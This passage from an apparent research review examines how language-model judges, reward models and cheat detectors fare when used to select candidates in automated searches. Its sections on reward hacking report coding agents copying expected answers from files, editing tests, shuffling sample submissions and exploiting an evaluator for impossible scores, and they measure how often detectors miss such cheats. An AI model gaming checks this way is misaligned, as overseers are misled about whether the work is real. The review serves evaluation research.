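The correlation also depends on how much the charts differ. If their scores have a spread of 25 points, a correlation of 0.895 means a random error of about 8.6 points. Late in a search, the candidates' scores might have a spread of only 5 points, and the same error would then give a correlation of about 0.25. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge was steadier on better charts, which would reduce this problem, but their published statistics imply that they tested only about 15 charts.

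In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer 15,336 questions with answer keys many times each, then rank its own answers by their reasoning. On most questions, it tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but it did worse than chance on the questions where it produced the fewest right answers. Its ranking improved as right answers became more common, and was halfway between chance and its best level when about 15% of its answers were right.

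The pattern remained when Ji and colleagues always showed the judge two right answers and six wrong ones, so the shortage of right answers does not fully explain it. On hard questions, wrong reasoning seems harder to tell from right reasoning. This kind of judge is least trustworthy on problems the model rarely solves, which is where a search is most useful.

Letting the judge inspect more evidence can help. Zhuge and colleagues' judging agent agreed with the human experts on 90% of requirements for projects built by OpenHands, another coding system, while the plain model judge agreed on 60%. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tested the same idea on 155 tasks in three areas, and there too, judges that could interact with the environment did consistently better than plain ones.

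### Selecting with one judge and scoring with another

One experiment would settle most of these doubts about MADE. The search would run as before, with gpt-4o selecting. People who had not seen the judge's scores would then compare the final solutions with the initial ones, without knowing which were which. For software, the final score could come from running the programs. The experiment would also need a control in which the same judge chose from independent samples, using the same amount of compute. If the judge's scores rose but the human comparisons or program tests showed no improvement, the search would mainly have found solutions that fit the judge's preferences.

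Teng, Cai and An separated selection from scoring in this way in *JET* (September 2026), though with a different system. They evolved programs that control a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store that calculates a reward for each purchase. The search had no access to these rewards on the tasks it was adapting to. Instead, it used scores from the model that wrote the programs, from a judge with a fixed scoring guide, or from a judge they had first tuned on other shopping tasks with known rewards. They then measured the true reward on tasks that the search had never used.

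| Signal guiding the search | Reward, basic start | Exact successes, basic start | Reward, optimised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | 0.639 |
| Model's own scores | 0.626 | 24.8% | – |
| Judge with fixed guide | 0.701 | 37.2% | 0.670 |
| Judge tuned on known rewards | 0.792 | 50.6% | 0.695 |

The basic starting program earned only about 0.31 on the tasks used during the search, so all three signals accompanied large real gains. These gains are much better evidence than a score from the judge that selected the candidates. The results also favor a fixed guide over the model's own scores, although the two did about equally well (0.62 and 0.63) on a second task, pushing a block into position. The tuned judge did best, but its advantage came from outside information.

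When the search started from an already good program, the fixed guide added only 0.03, which is within the variation between its five runs. No search used randomly chosen programs either, so some of the gain when starting from the basic program may come from showing the model records of earlier attempts.

The judges seem to have helped mainly by influencing what the model wrote next. The program that the search chose was on average only 0.008 worse than the best it had written when it used the fixed guide, and only 0.012 worse when it used the model's own scores. Both searches chose well from the programs they had written, but the search with the guide had written better ones.

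The fixed guide achieved this even though its score for a single attempt was off by about 0.23 on average. Teng and colleagues averaged each program's scores over many shopping tasks, so random errors partly cancelled, and errors that affected all programs equally did not change their order. MADE is less protected from scoring errors because it judges each solution on a single task.

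## What selection does to a judge's systematic errors

Averaging scores over many tasks, as Teng and colleagues did, does not remove an error that favors the same programs on every task. Systematic error of this kind in a model judge's verdicts is called *judge bias*. The third premise of the case for self-judgment is that these errors are not correlated with what the search can vary.

### Biases in model judges

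Model judges tend to favor longer answers, polished writing and their own output. Their verdicts can also depend on which of two answers comes first, and many judges approve answers they should reject. Judging each pair in both orders, as Duel-Evolve does, deals with the order effect but not the other biases.

Leniency varies widely between models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), small open models judged their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B approved 65% of its wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B approved 13%. A judge can also miss a serious fault in polished code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge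 noticed that the code silently discarded every error but praised this as defensive.

Researchers disagree most about self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could often recognize their own text, and that the better they recognized it, the more they favored it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites that work as part of the evidence for the bias, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested. But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, or because it is unsure and nearly guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and concluded that the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance, though some evidence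 of bias remained.

A bias affects selection only if it changes some candidates' scores more than others, so self-preference may do little harm when one model writes all the candidates and they all get the same advantage. It matters more when the search compares a model's revision with a human-written text, or mixes candidates from several models.

### Choosing the best of 100

A simple model shows how much a bias costs. Suppose each candidate has a quality and an irrelevant appeal, such as confident wording. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The judge's score is

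score = quality + λ × appeal

where λ measures how strongly appeal influences the judge. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge picks a candidate of quality 2.51. A biased judge picks one of quality 2.51/√(1 + λ²).

| λ | Random pairs ranked correctly | Winner's quality | Winner's appeal | Candidates a perfect judge would need for the same quality |
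|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.12 | 2.24 | about 5 |

A judge with λ = 1 ranks three out of four random pairs correctly, but selecting with it wastes most of the search. A perfect judge would have needed only 16 candidates to find an equally good one.

This is the same calculation as for the winner's curse, with λ in place of the spread of the random errors, but asking the same judge again does not reduce λ. If each verdict also has a random error with a spread of 1, a judge with λ = 1 picks a winner of quality 1.45 after one verdict per candidate, 1.67 after four, and never more than 1.77 however many verdicts it gives.

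Adding candidates helps, but slowly. With λ = 2, the candidate the judge scores highest among 10,000 has an expected quality of 1.72, slightly below that of the highest-scoring candidate among 100 with λ = 1.

### When appeal costs quality

In this model, a biased judge slows improvement in quality but never makes quality fall. This result depends on the assumption that quality and appeal are independent, but a search that edits its candidates can often raise one at the expense of the other.

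Suppose λ is 1, and a search always makes the edit that raises an essay's score most. Three available corrections would add 3, 2 and 1 units of quality. The search can also turn a careful claim into a bold one, any number of times. Each such edit adds 2 units of appeal and removes 0.5 units of quality, so the score rises by 1.5. The search makes the two larger corrections first, and quality rises from 0 to 5. It never makes the third, because that would raise the score by only 1. After ten bold claims, the score has reached 20 and quality is back at 0.

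In general, an edit that lowers quality still raises the score if λ times the gain in appeal is larger than the loss in quality. How long quality improves before it starts to fall depends on how many large corrections remain.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with an imperfect reward. Over training, its answers grew by 86 words on average and included more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

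### Searching harder against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used the smaller ones to pick the best of n answers, and checked the winners with the large one. The true score followed

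R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score reaches its maximum of 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and has fallen to 1.16 at n = 60,000, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

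Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. They attribute the decline to selection reaching unusual answers, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. They point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused it.

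A newer study suggests that extra training data allows only a slightly longer search. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained Qwen3 models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then searched up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest true score reached. This peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Plain ln M fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

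They also proved a limit for a simplified case. If quality has a spread of σ, the gain from selection is at most

σ √(2 × min(d², ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. For the best of 100, d² is 3.62 and the first part of the limit is 2.69σ, a little above the 2.51σ that a perfect judge achieves. The second part doesn't depend on the search at all. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 1%, it is 2.47σ, and the overall limit stops rising at about 56 candidates.

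Both studies concern reward models trained on comparisons, so their formulas can't predict when a search guided by a prompted judge will peak. Both also used a large reward model as the "truth", so neither could have detected any weakness that model shares with people.

### A model that grades its own revisions

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for the same divergence without any training. In each of five rounds, a model graded a college application essay against a scoring guide and wrote comments, and the same model then revised the essay. Three people independently graded each version. With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. Both continued to rise only for grammar and punctuation.

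When GPT-3.5 graded each version without seeing the earlier conversation, its grades stayed close to the human ones, so poor judging alone does not explain the inflation. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. The inflation seems to depend on the writer and the judge seeing the same conversation history, so judging each candidate in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human grades for its later drafts were rising.

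Pan and colleagues did not use a selection step, since each revision replaced the last whether or not it scored higher. They also used only 23 starting essays and two old models, a narrow basis for claims about current systems.

### Mistakes that convince other judges too

Judging each answer in a fresh conversation doesn't help if the judge finds the mistake convincing. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer mathematics problems, judge the answers in isolation, and then train on its own preferences. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly.

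The new mistakes were not padded. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, with neat working and bad arithmetic. They also convinced models that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
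| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The three judges tended to accept the same mistakes, but this explains only part of the panel's failure. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers after training that, even if their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47% of them. In the quality-and-appeal model, averaging judges helps only if each responds to a different kind of appeal. Averaging two judges with λ = 1 and unrelated biases would raise the winner's quality to 2.05, while identical biases would leave it at 1.77. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that varied panels reduce some biases and that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation without ending it.

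Neither a stronger judge nor reasoning before judging reliably prevents exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against checklists and found that a stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation. But when the checklist left out important kinds of failure, strong judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before judging do better on ordinary tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them.

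### A search with current models

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a small evolutionary search. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python functions per round for twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring functions from each round seeded the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the functions using a widely available template. Hidden tests then showed which functions were correct.

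One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning function also merged intervals that did not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The visible tests contained no such case. Opus 4.8 found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave that as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 functions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

Selection probably contributed little to the failure here. There were so many faulty functions that several of the first eight must already have had the fault, at least in the second run. Sonnet 5 tended to make the mistake when writing functions, and Opus 4.8 tended to make the same mistake. When asked to solve the task itself, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and as the judge it let through only 4 faulty functions of 96.

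As a remedy, Zhou proposed making the judge write its own answer first and accept only candidates that match it. On the mathematics problems, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. Gozel tried it with Opus 4.8 on two tasks, the second of which was reading durations from text. The table gives the number of high-scoring but faulty functions in each run.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
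|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own answer was wrong. With ordinary judging, both runs had recovered by the last round and produced correct functions. When the judge answered first, one run ended with functions that passed exactly as many hidden checks as the judge's faulty answer. Having the judge answer first protects a search from persuasive candidates but makes it depend on the judge's ability to do the task. It also requires answers that can be checked for a match, so it doesn't suit essays.

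The experiment covers four small tasks. The other two were so easy that the models made no mistakes to exploit. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the candidates' records and the tests so that others can check them.

### Which flaws a search finds

A judge can have a flaw that no candidate ever triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured how often a model writes a given kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepts it, then multiplied the two rates to get what they call *exposure*. Their 14 kinds of worthless answer included a lone opening brace, which one judge accepted on 63% of mathematics problems.

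They then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with a judge as the only source of reward. The model began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A flaw that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is more dangerous than one that appears in 0.01% of answers and always fools it.

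This makes the third premise more precise. The judge's errors line up with the search when it approves mistakes that the generator often makes. Self-judgment makes this more likely, because the misconception that leads a model to make a mistake can also lead it to approve that mistake.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model to write the worthless answers, which were otherwise so rare that the model didn't exploit even the most vulnerable judge within 300 training steps. In the main runs, the model was rewarded at least 234 times for exploiting a flaw before the exploit took hold, but an evolutionary search that keeps its highest-scoring candidate may need to find a flaw only once.

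### A field report from ten production suites

In September 2026, Wahi published an account of what went wrong during months of running systems that rewrite prompts automatically. Nine of the ten test suites concerned legal and commercial documents, and the tenth rated code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the paper's text describes twelve, and sorts them into four classes. The table's last column adds a distinction that the paper's title obscures.

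| Class | Examples | Would a perfect judge have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | Rating dangerous code 4 out of 5; treating a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal three-year term | Yes |
| Test software and metrics | Turning unreadable output into a rating of 3; failing correct quotations for being too short | No |
| Wrong reference labels | A loading program reversed some human decisions | No |
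| Reward hacking | Agents read the answer key; a prompt copied the judge's favorite terms | Only the copied terms |

In one experiment, a search rewrote a judge's instructions to make its code ratings match the reference ratings. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, and the test software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the broken prompt. The fitness signal was this error, calculated by ordinary code, rather than a judge's opinion.

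In the other, agents found the expected answers in files containing earlier results and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. A better judge would not have helped, because the copied answers matched the key.

In the clearest case of a search exploiting a judge, the judge checked whether an explanation agreed with a human reviewer's, and it gave too much weight to certain terms. The search rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

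### Rewriting the guide or changing the order

Wahi also reports six rounds of the automatic loop that revised the code judge's instructions. Four rounds made changes such as stricter definitions and limits on the score for known faults, but brought no lasting progress. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after. Its exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and its average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

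However, the first version of the judge had already reached 46.3%, or 25 exact matches on 54 code directories, compared with 28 in the last round. Three more matches in a single run are weak evidence. People had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the other 39. Asking for reasons first takes little effort and is worth trying, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't show that rewriting a guide is useless. In Teng and colleagues' basic shopping test, a fixed guide clearly beat the model's own scores.

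### How PROCTOR limits the judge

Wahi's answer to these failures is a system called PROCTOR, which gives no single component the power to propose a change, approve it and apply it:

1. One model call diagnoses the failed cases, and another drafts a small edit to the prompt.
2. Ordinary code rejects drafts that make too many edits, tell the agent to read files, or break the output format.
3. A model judge called the Teacher checks whether the edit states a general rule or merely memorises a case. It can't overrule a rejection from the previous step.
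4. A coordinating agent applies the edit and reruns the tests. It keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases has not dropped.

Agents run in a sandbox that contains no stored answers. Some suites also contain a planted case that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

In about fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six were edits the Teacher had approved but which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count of 13 seems a little high, since it includes the placeholder prompt, which the paper elsewhere says only a human audit caught.

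The final gate is also less independent than it appears, because a model judge decides whether each case passes in the two contract suites. An edit that only exploits this judge's biases would therefore survive. This affects the report's best evidence of real improvement, which comes from one of these suites. After one search, nine more of the 81 training cases and two more of the 19 held-out cases passed. The similar gains suggest that the prompt was not just fitted to the training cases, but fitting it to the judge's biases would also raise both pass rates.

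The report is one author's account of internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. All the models came from a single family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each figure comes from one run. The report shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

### When a biased judge is good enough

Supporters of model judges can accept all this and reply that selection needs only a useful judge. The quality-and-appeal model supports this argument when candidates differ greatly in quality. The table shows how much of a perfect judge's gain a biased judge achieves as the spread of quality changes and the spread of appeal stays at 1.

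| Spread of quality | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 83% |
| 1 | 71% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 24% |

A first batch in which some programs crash and others work resembles the top row, and even a strongly biased judge will choose well from it. After many rounds, the survivors are similar in quality but may still differ in wording, so the same judge chooses mostly by appeal. Teng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with large real gains from a poor starting program and hardly any from a good one.

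A short search is less likely to come across a rare flaw in the judge, even though in the basic model a biased judge achieves the same share of the possible gain with 10 candidates as with 10,000. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits such a flaw, ten candidates will include one only about 1% of the time. A short search can also stop before the large corrections run out and most edits start to make candidates more appealing to the judge but lower in quality.

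Judge bias also does less harm when good candidates are common, though a search then has little left to gain. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge can't overstate the pass rate by more than 10 points. When Zhou's models could reason in writing, they were right at least three quarters of the time, and the gap between the approval rate and accuracy was about 9 to 13 points instead of 74. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepted had little advantage over the many correct ones.

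Two checks can show beforehand whether a judge is likely to be good enough. The first is to ask the judge to solve the tasks itself. Asking Opus 4.8 to solve Gozel's four tasks three times each cost about 15 pence and correctly flagged the two on which it was unreliable. The second is to measure exposure, which takes a few thousand sample answers. But the first check needs hidden tests and the second needs a way to recognise worthless answers, so neither is readily available for an essay or a research plan.

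## Combining model judgment with external checks

When a task has an external evaluator, a search can use a model judge without relying on it for the whole score. The table lists five roles for the model, in roughly increasing order of authority.

| Role of the model | Errors it can introduce | What an external check still catches |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the generator | Bad suggestions waste attempts | Any bad candidates that result |
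| Filters before a costly test | Good candidates never reach the test | Bad candidates that the model approved |
| Vetoes candidates after the test | Honest high scorers drop out, and some cheats stay in | Honest candidates that perform badly |
| Supplies one term in the score | Appealing candidates beat better ones | Large losses on the measured terms |
| Writes the evaluator | The search pursues the wrong goal | Nothing, unless a separate test measures the real goal |

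Advice is the safest role for the model's judgment because the external score still decides which candidates survive. In Lee and colleagues' search for molecules, shuffled explanations made the results slightly worse than independent sampling, but the docking program still scored every molecule, so bad advice couldn't raise a weak molecule's score. The main danger is that a suggestion will lead the generator to a loophole in the evaluator, which will then reward candidates that exploit it.

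### Screening 1,000 candidates

Suppose a model has written 1,000 candidates, 20 of them good, and the budget covers 50 exact tests. Testing 50 at random finds one good candidate on average. A cheap judge could read all 1,000 first and approve a share t of the good ones (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). It then approves 20t + 980f candidates. If that is more than 50, testing 50 of them finds on average

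50 × 20t / (20t + 980f)

good candidates. If it is fewer than 50, the search can test them all and spend the remaining tests on randomly chosen rejects.

| True-positive rate, t | False-positive rate, f | Candidates approved | Good ones found in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 1.0 |
| 80% | 30% | 310 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 114 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 10% | 118 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 5% | 65 | 12.3 |
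| 80% | 1% | 26 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 1% | 20 | 10.3 |

Bad candidates outnumber good ones by 49 to 1, so the false-positive rate usually matters more than the true-positive rate. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% yields about five more good candidates, while raising the true-positive rate from 80% to 100% yields only 1.5 more. Once fewer than 50 candidates pass, the true-positive rate limits the yield. If the judge gives finer scores, the search can test exactly the top 50, and the yield is 20t, where t is the share of all good candidates that rank in the top 50.

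Real judges may do much worse than those in the better rows of the table. Campos and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen3-Coder approved correct programs about 2.6 times as often as incorrect ones on contest problems, and 1.3 times as often on tasks that use software libraries. At those ratios, the 50 tests would find about 2.5 good candidates on the contest problems and 1.3 on the library tasks. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the figures pool easy and hard problems.

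Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on the price of each verdict. If an exact test costs $10 and a verdict costs 5 cents, the whole procedure costs $550. The same money would buy 55 random tests, which would find 1.1 good candidates, so even a weak judge is slightly better than none. At $1 per verdict, the procedure costs $1,500, and 150 random tests would find three good candidates, more than a judge with a ratio of 2.6 would find. *Scaling Science* (2026) similarly argues that in laboratory work, another round of cheap screening may save nothing if computation can't reliably predict the property of interest.

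The exact test discards every bad candidate that the judge approved, so a false positive wastes only one test. But it can't correct a false negative. With t at 80% and f at 10%, the judge rejects four good candidates along with 882 bad ones. Testing five of those rejects at random has only about a 2% chance of finding a good one. The harm is greater if the judge always rejects the same unusual approach, because the search then never measures that approach or builds on it.

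*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a filter used only to catch cheating. During reinforcement learning, models that were learning to write machine learning programs had started to cheat on difficult tasks, for example by shuffling the sample submission and handing it in as their answer. The developers had OpenAI's o3-mini read each program before it ran. If o3-mini detected cheating, the program received a reward of −0.5 and never ran. This saves computation, but a program flagged by mistake never gets a test that could correct the error. Valid scores earned rewards between 0 and 1, so an honest program flagged by mistake received a lower reward than even the weakest valid one.

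### A veto on high scores

A veto overrides a measured score but leaves it on record, so a person can review the decision. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search with such a veto in which coding agents edit and test programs. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents. Wahi's PROCTOR gives ordinary code a similar veto, which its model judge can't overrule.

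They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the detector was always GPT-5.1-codex-mini. The table gives the best valid score from two runs in each condition.

| Model writing the programs | Detector | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
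| GPT-5.2-codex | off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the detector improved the stronger model's search, but the best scores with and without it are the same. In two other comparisons, where the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts, both models did better without a detector. Two runs per condition are too few to show that the detector harms the search, though it does use tokens that could have been used to generate more programs.

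Without the detector, GPT-5.2-codex exploited a loophole in the evaluator and recorded scores above 10 billion, although no real packing can exceed about 2.88. This limit is √(26/π), because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal. The researchers removed scores above 3 only after the run, so the exploiting programs had been available as parents during the search. The search still found an excellent packing, perhaps because it drew 30% of its parents from outside the top fifth.

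On this task, a numerical limit caught the cheating that the detector was meant to catch. A model would be more useful when the highest possible score is unknown or when cheating raises the score only slightly.

They also report that the more capable model exploited the evaluator more often. The detector flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-codex's programs (16.6% when the agents had the database) and none of GPT-5.1-codex-mini's. They do not report how often the detector was right, but the impossible scores appeared only with the more capable model, which supports their claim for these two models and this task.

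### Recognising a cheat

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examines the question of accuracy that Vesper's experiments leave open. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with a folder that contained the test cases and the testing script. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program, or edit the tests. The researchers also withheld up to 30% of each problem's test cases. A model judge saw only the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a cheat, a partial method that happens to pass many tests, or an honest attempt.

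GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from two agents. It raised three false alarms and missed two of the 12 cheats, for a false-positive rate of about 1% and a false-negative rate of 16.7%. On problems with a clear specification, it raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cheats, but there were only four. People only spot-checked the submissions that no automatic method had flagged, so these figures could leave out cheats that every method missed.

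Held-out tests added little to the judge's verdicts. Of the fourteen submissions from three agents that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, only seven were cheats. Three were partial methods, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, partial methods from Claude Code also passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues still recommend held-out tests as a first filter that takes little compute, because no cheating program with wrong answers passed all the held-out tests on a clearly specified problem.

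Recognising a cheat may be easier than ranking honest solutions. Gabor and colleagues recall that GenProg, an early genetic programming system, returned an empty list when it had to sort one. A judge doesn't need to know how to write a fast sorting routine to see that such a program doesn't sort. Cheats are often visible in the code, for example as a line that opens the test file. To rank two honest programs, the judge would have to predict which runs faster or handles more cases, which an external test can measure directly. A model is therefore more likely to judge well when it is used to veto cheats than when it is used to rank honest programs.

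This advantage disappears when it is unclear what counts as cheating. On one problem in the benchmark, a huge number of answers are correct for one input, but the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1, so an agent can hardly pass without copying that pair. Both cheats that GPT-5 missed were on problems with an incorrect test case. GPT-5 had not seen the tests, so a program written to match the incorrect case looked to it like an honest mistake.

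Some cheats also leave no visible sign. Gallego's rewritten subroutine was ordinary code that became slow only in an untested mode, and Georgiev and colleagues' irregular functions exploited an error in numerical integration. Larger projects are harder to judge too. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a judge of GPT-5's more complex work had the same false-negative rate but raised false alarms 4.6% of the time.

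A detector's miss rate will tend to rise during an evolutionary search, so a low rate on a benchmark of single submissions does not guarantee a low one later. If the detector misses one cheating program in six, the missed programs survive the veto, and their inflated scores make them likely parents. Their descendants inherit whatever hid the cheat from the detector.

Even so, an imperfect veto can prevent many slow, exact tests from being wasted. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates exploit a loophole in a fast simulator, and all of them score above every legitimate candidate. Exact tests of the top 50 would then find nothing useful. A detector with GPT-5's error rates would miss about 13 of the 80, so 37 of the 50 exact tests would go to legitimate candidates.

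### One term in the score

A model can also grade a property that is hard to measure with code, and the search can use that grade alongside its other measurements. AlphaEvolve, for example, can optionally have a model grade programs for simplicity. The user can either include the grade among the scores that steer the search or discard programs that fail the criterion. Novikov and colleagues did not include this option when they tested AlphaEvolve's components, so their results don't show how much it helps.

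Suppose a program's score is its speedup in percent plus a model's grade for simplicity from 0 to 10. Program A is 12% faster than the original and gets a 4 for simplicity, for a total of 16. Program B is 9% faster and no simpler than A, but its tidy comments raise its grade to 8, for a total of 17. The timed run measured both programs correctly, but the search keeps B because the difference in grades outweighs A's speed advantage. In Gozel's search, the judge supplied half the score, which was enough to give many faulty functions high scores.

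A safer rule would use the grade only to choose between programs whose speeds differ by less than the timing error. A biased judge could then lose no more than that small difference in speed in each decision, although the losses could add up over many rounds. Google Cloud's stricter advice to AlphaEvolve customers rules out scores calculated by a language model.

### Models that write the evaluator

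A model has more influence when it decides what to measure. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model wrote reward functions, which are programs that score a robot's behavior during training. The search kept the reward functions that led to the best robot performance on an external measure.

Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, gave the model more control. Their search evolved programs for two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm had to move a tower of four cubes without putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, an agent in a kitchen had to put an apple in the microwave, turn the microwave on, and put bread in the fridge.

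The simulator could tell whether a program had completed the task, but early programs all failed, so this result couldn't guide the search. Before searching for programs, the system therefore evolved an evaluator that gives partial credit:

1. The system runs the starting program ten times and records what happens.
2. A language model writes eight evaluators, each of which turns the recordings into a score and detailed feedback.
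3. A language model compares the evaluators ten times, and the one with the most votes wins.
4. The model writes eight variations of the winner. After five generations, the system fixes the winning evaluator for the rest of the search.

The search for programs then used only this evaluator. The researchers recorded success in the simulator but did not use it for selection. The table gives average success rates over three complete runs of each method. The third row shows a version of Eureka that the researchers adapted to evolve programs directly.

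| Evaluator | Search method | Tower task | Kitchen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | MEMENTO | 97% | 100% |
| One first draft per run | MEMENTO | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved | Adapted Eureka | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved | MEMENTO without combining programs | 0% | 0% |

The success rates are good evidence because they come from the simulator, not the evaluator that guided the search. The final programs also succeeded in 78% of kitchens that the search had not used. The method never succeeded with a poor evaluator, or with a good evaluator and a weaker search.

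It is less clear that the voting helped. One comparison used a single draft, while the other used the outcome of 40 drafts over five generations, so repeated revision alone may explain the difference. A control that picked a random evaluator in each generation could have tested this. All the candidate evaluators scored recordings of the same starting program, so the voters couldn't check whether an evaluator ranked a better program above a worse one. Using ten votes reduces random error in the choice but doesn't remove a preference that all the voters share.

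Sygkounas and colleagues checked the evaluator's scores against later success. The correlations were 0.92 on the tower task and 0.87 in the kitchens, based on 54 selected programs for each task. These programs range from complete failures to near-perfect ones, so the correlations show that the evaluator can separate those extremes. They are weaker evidence that it can rank two programs that both nearly work.

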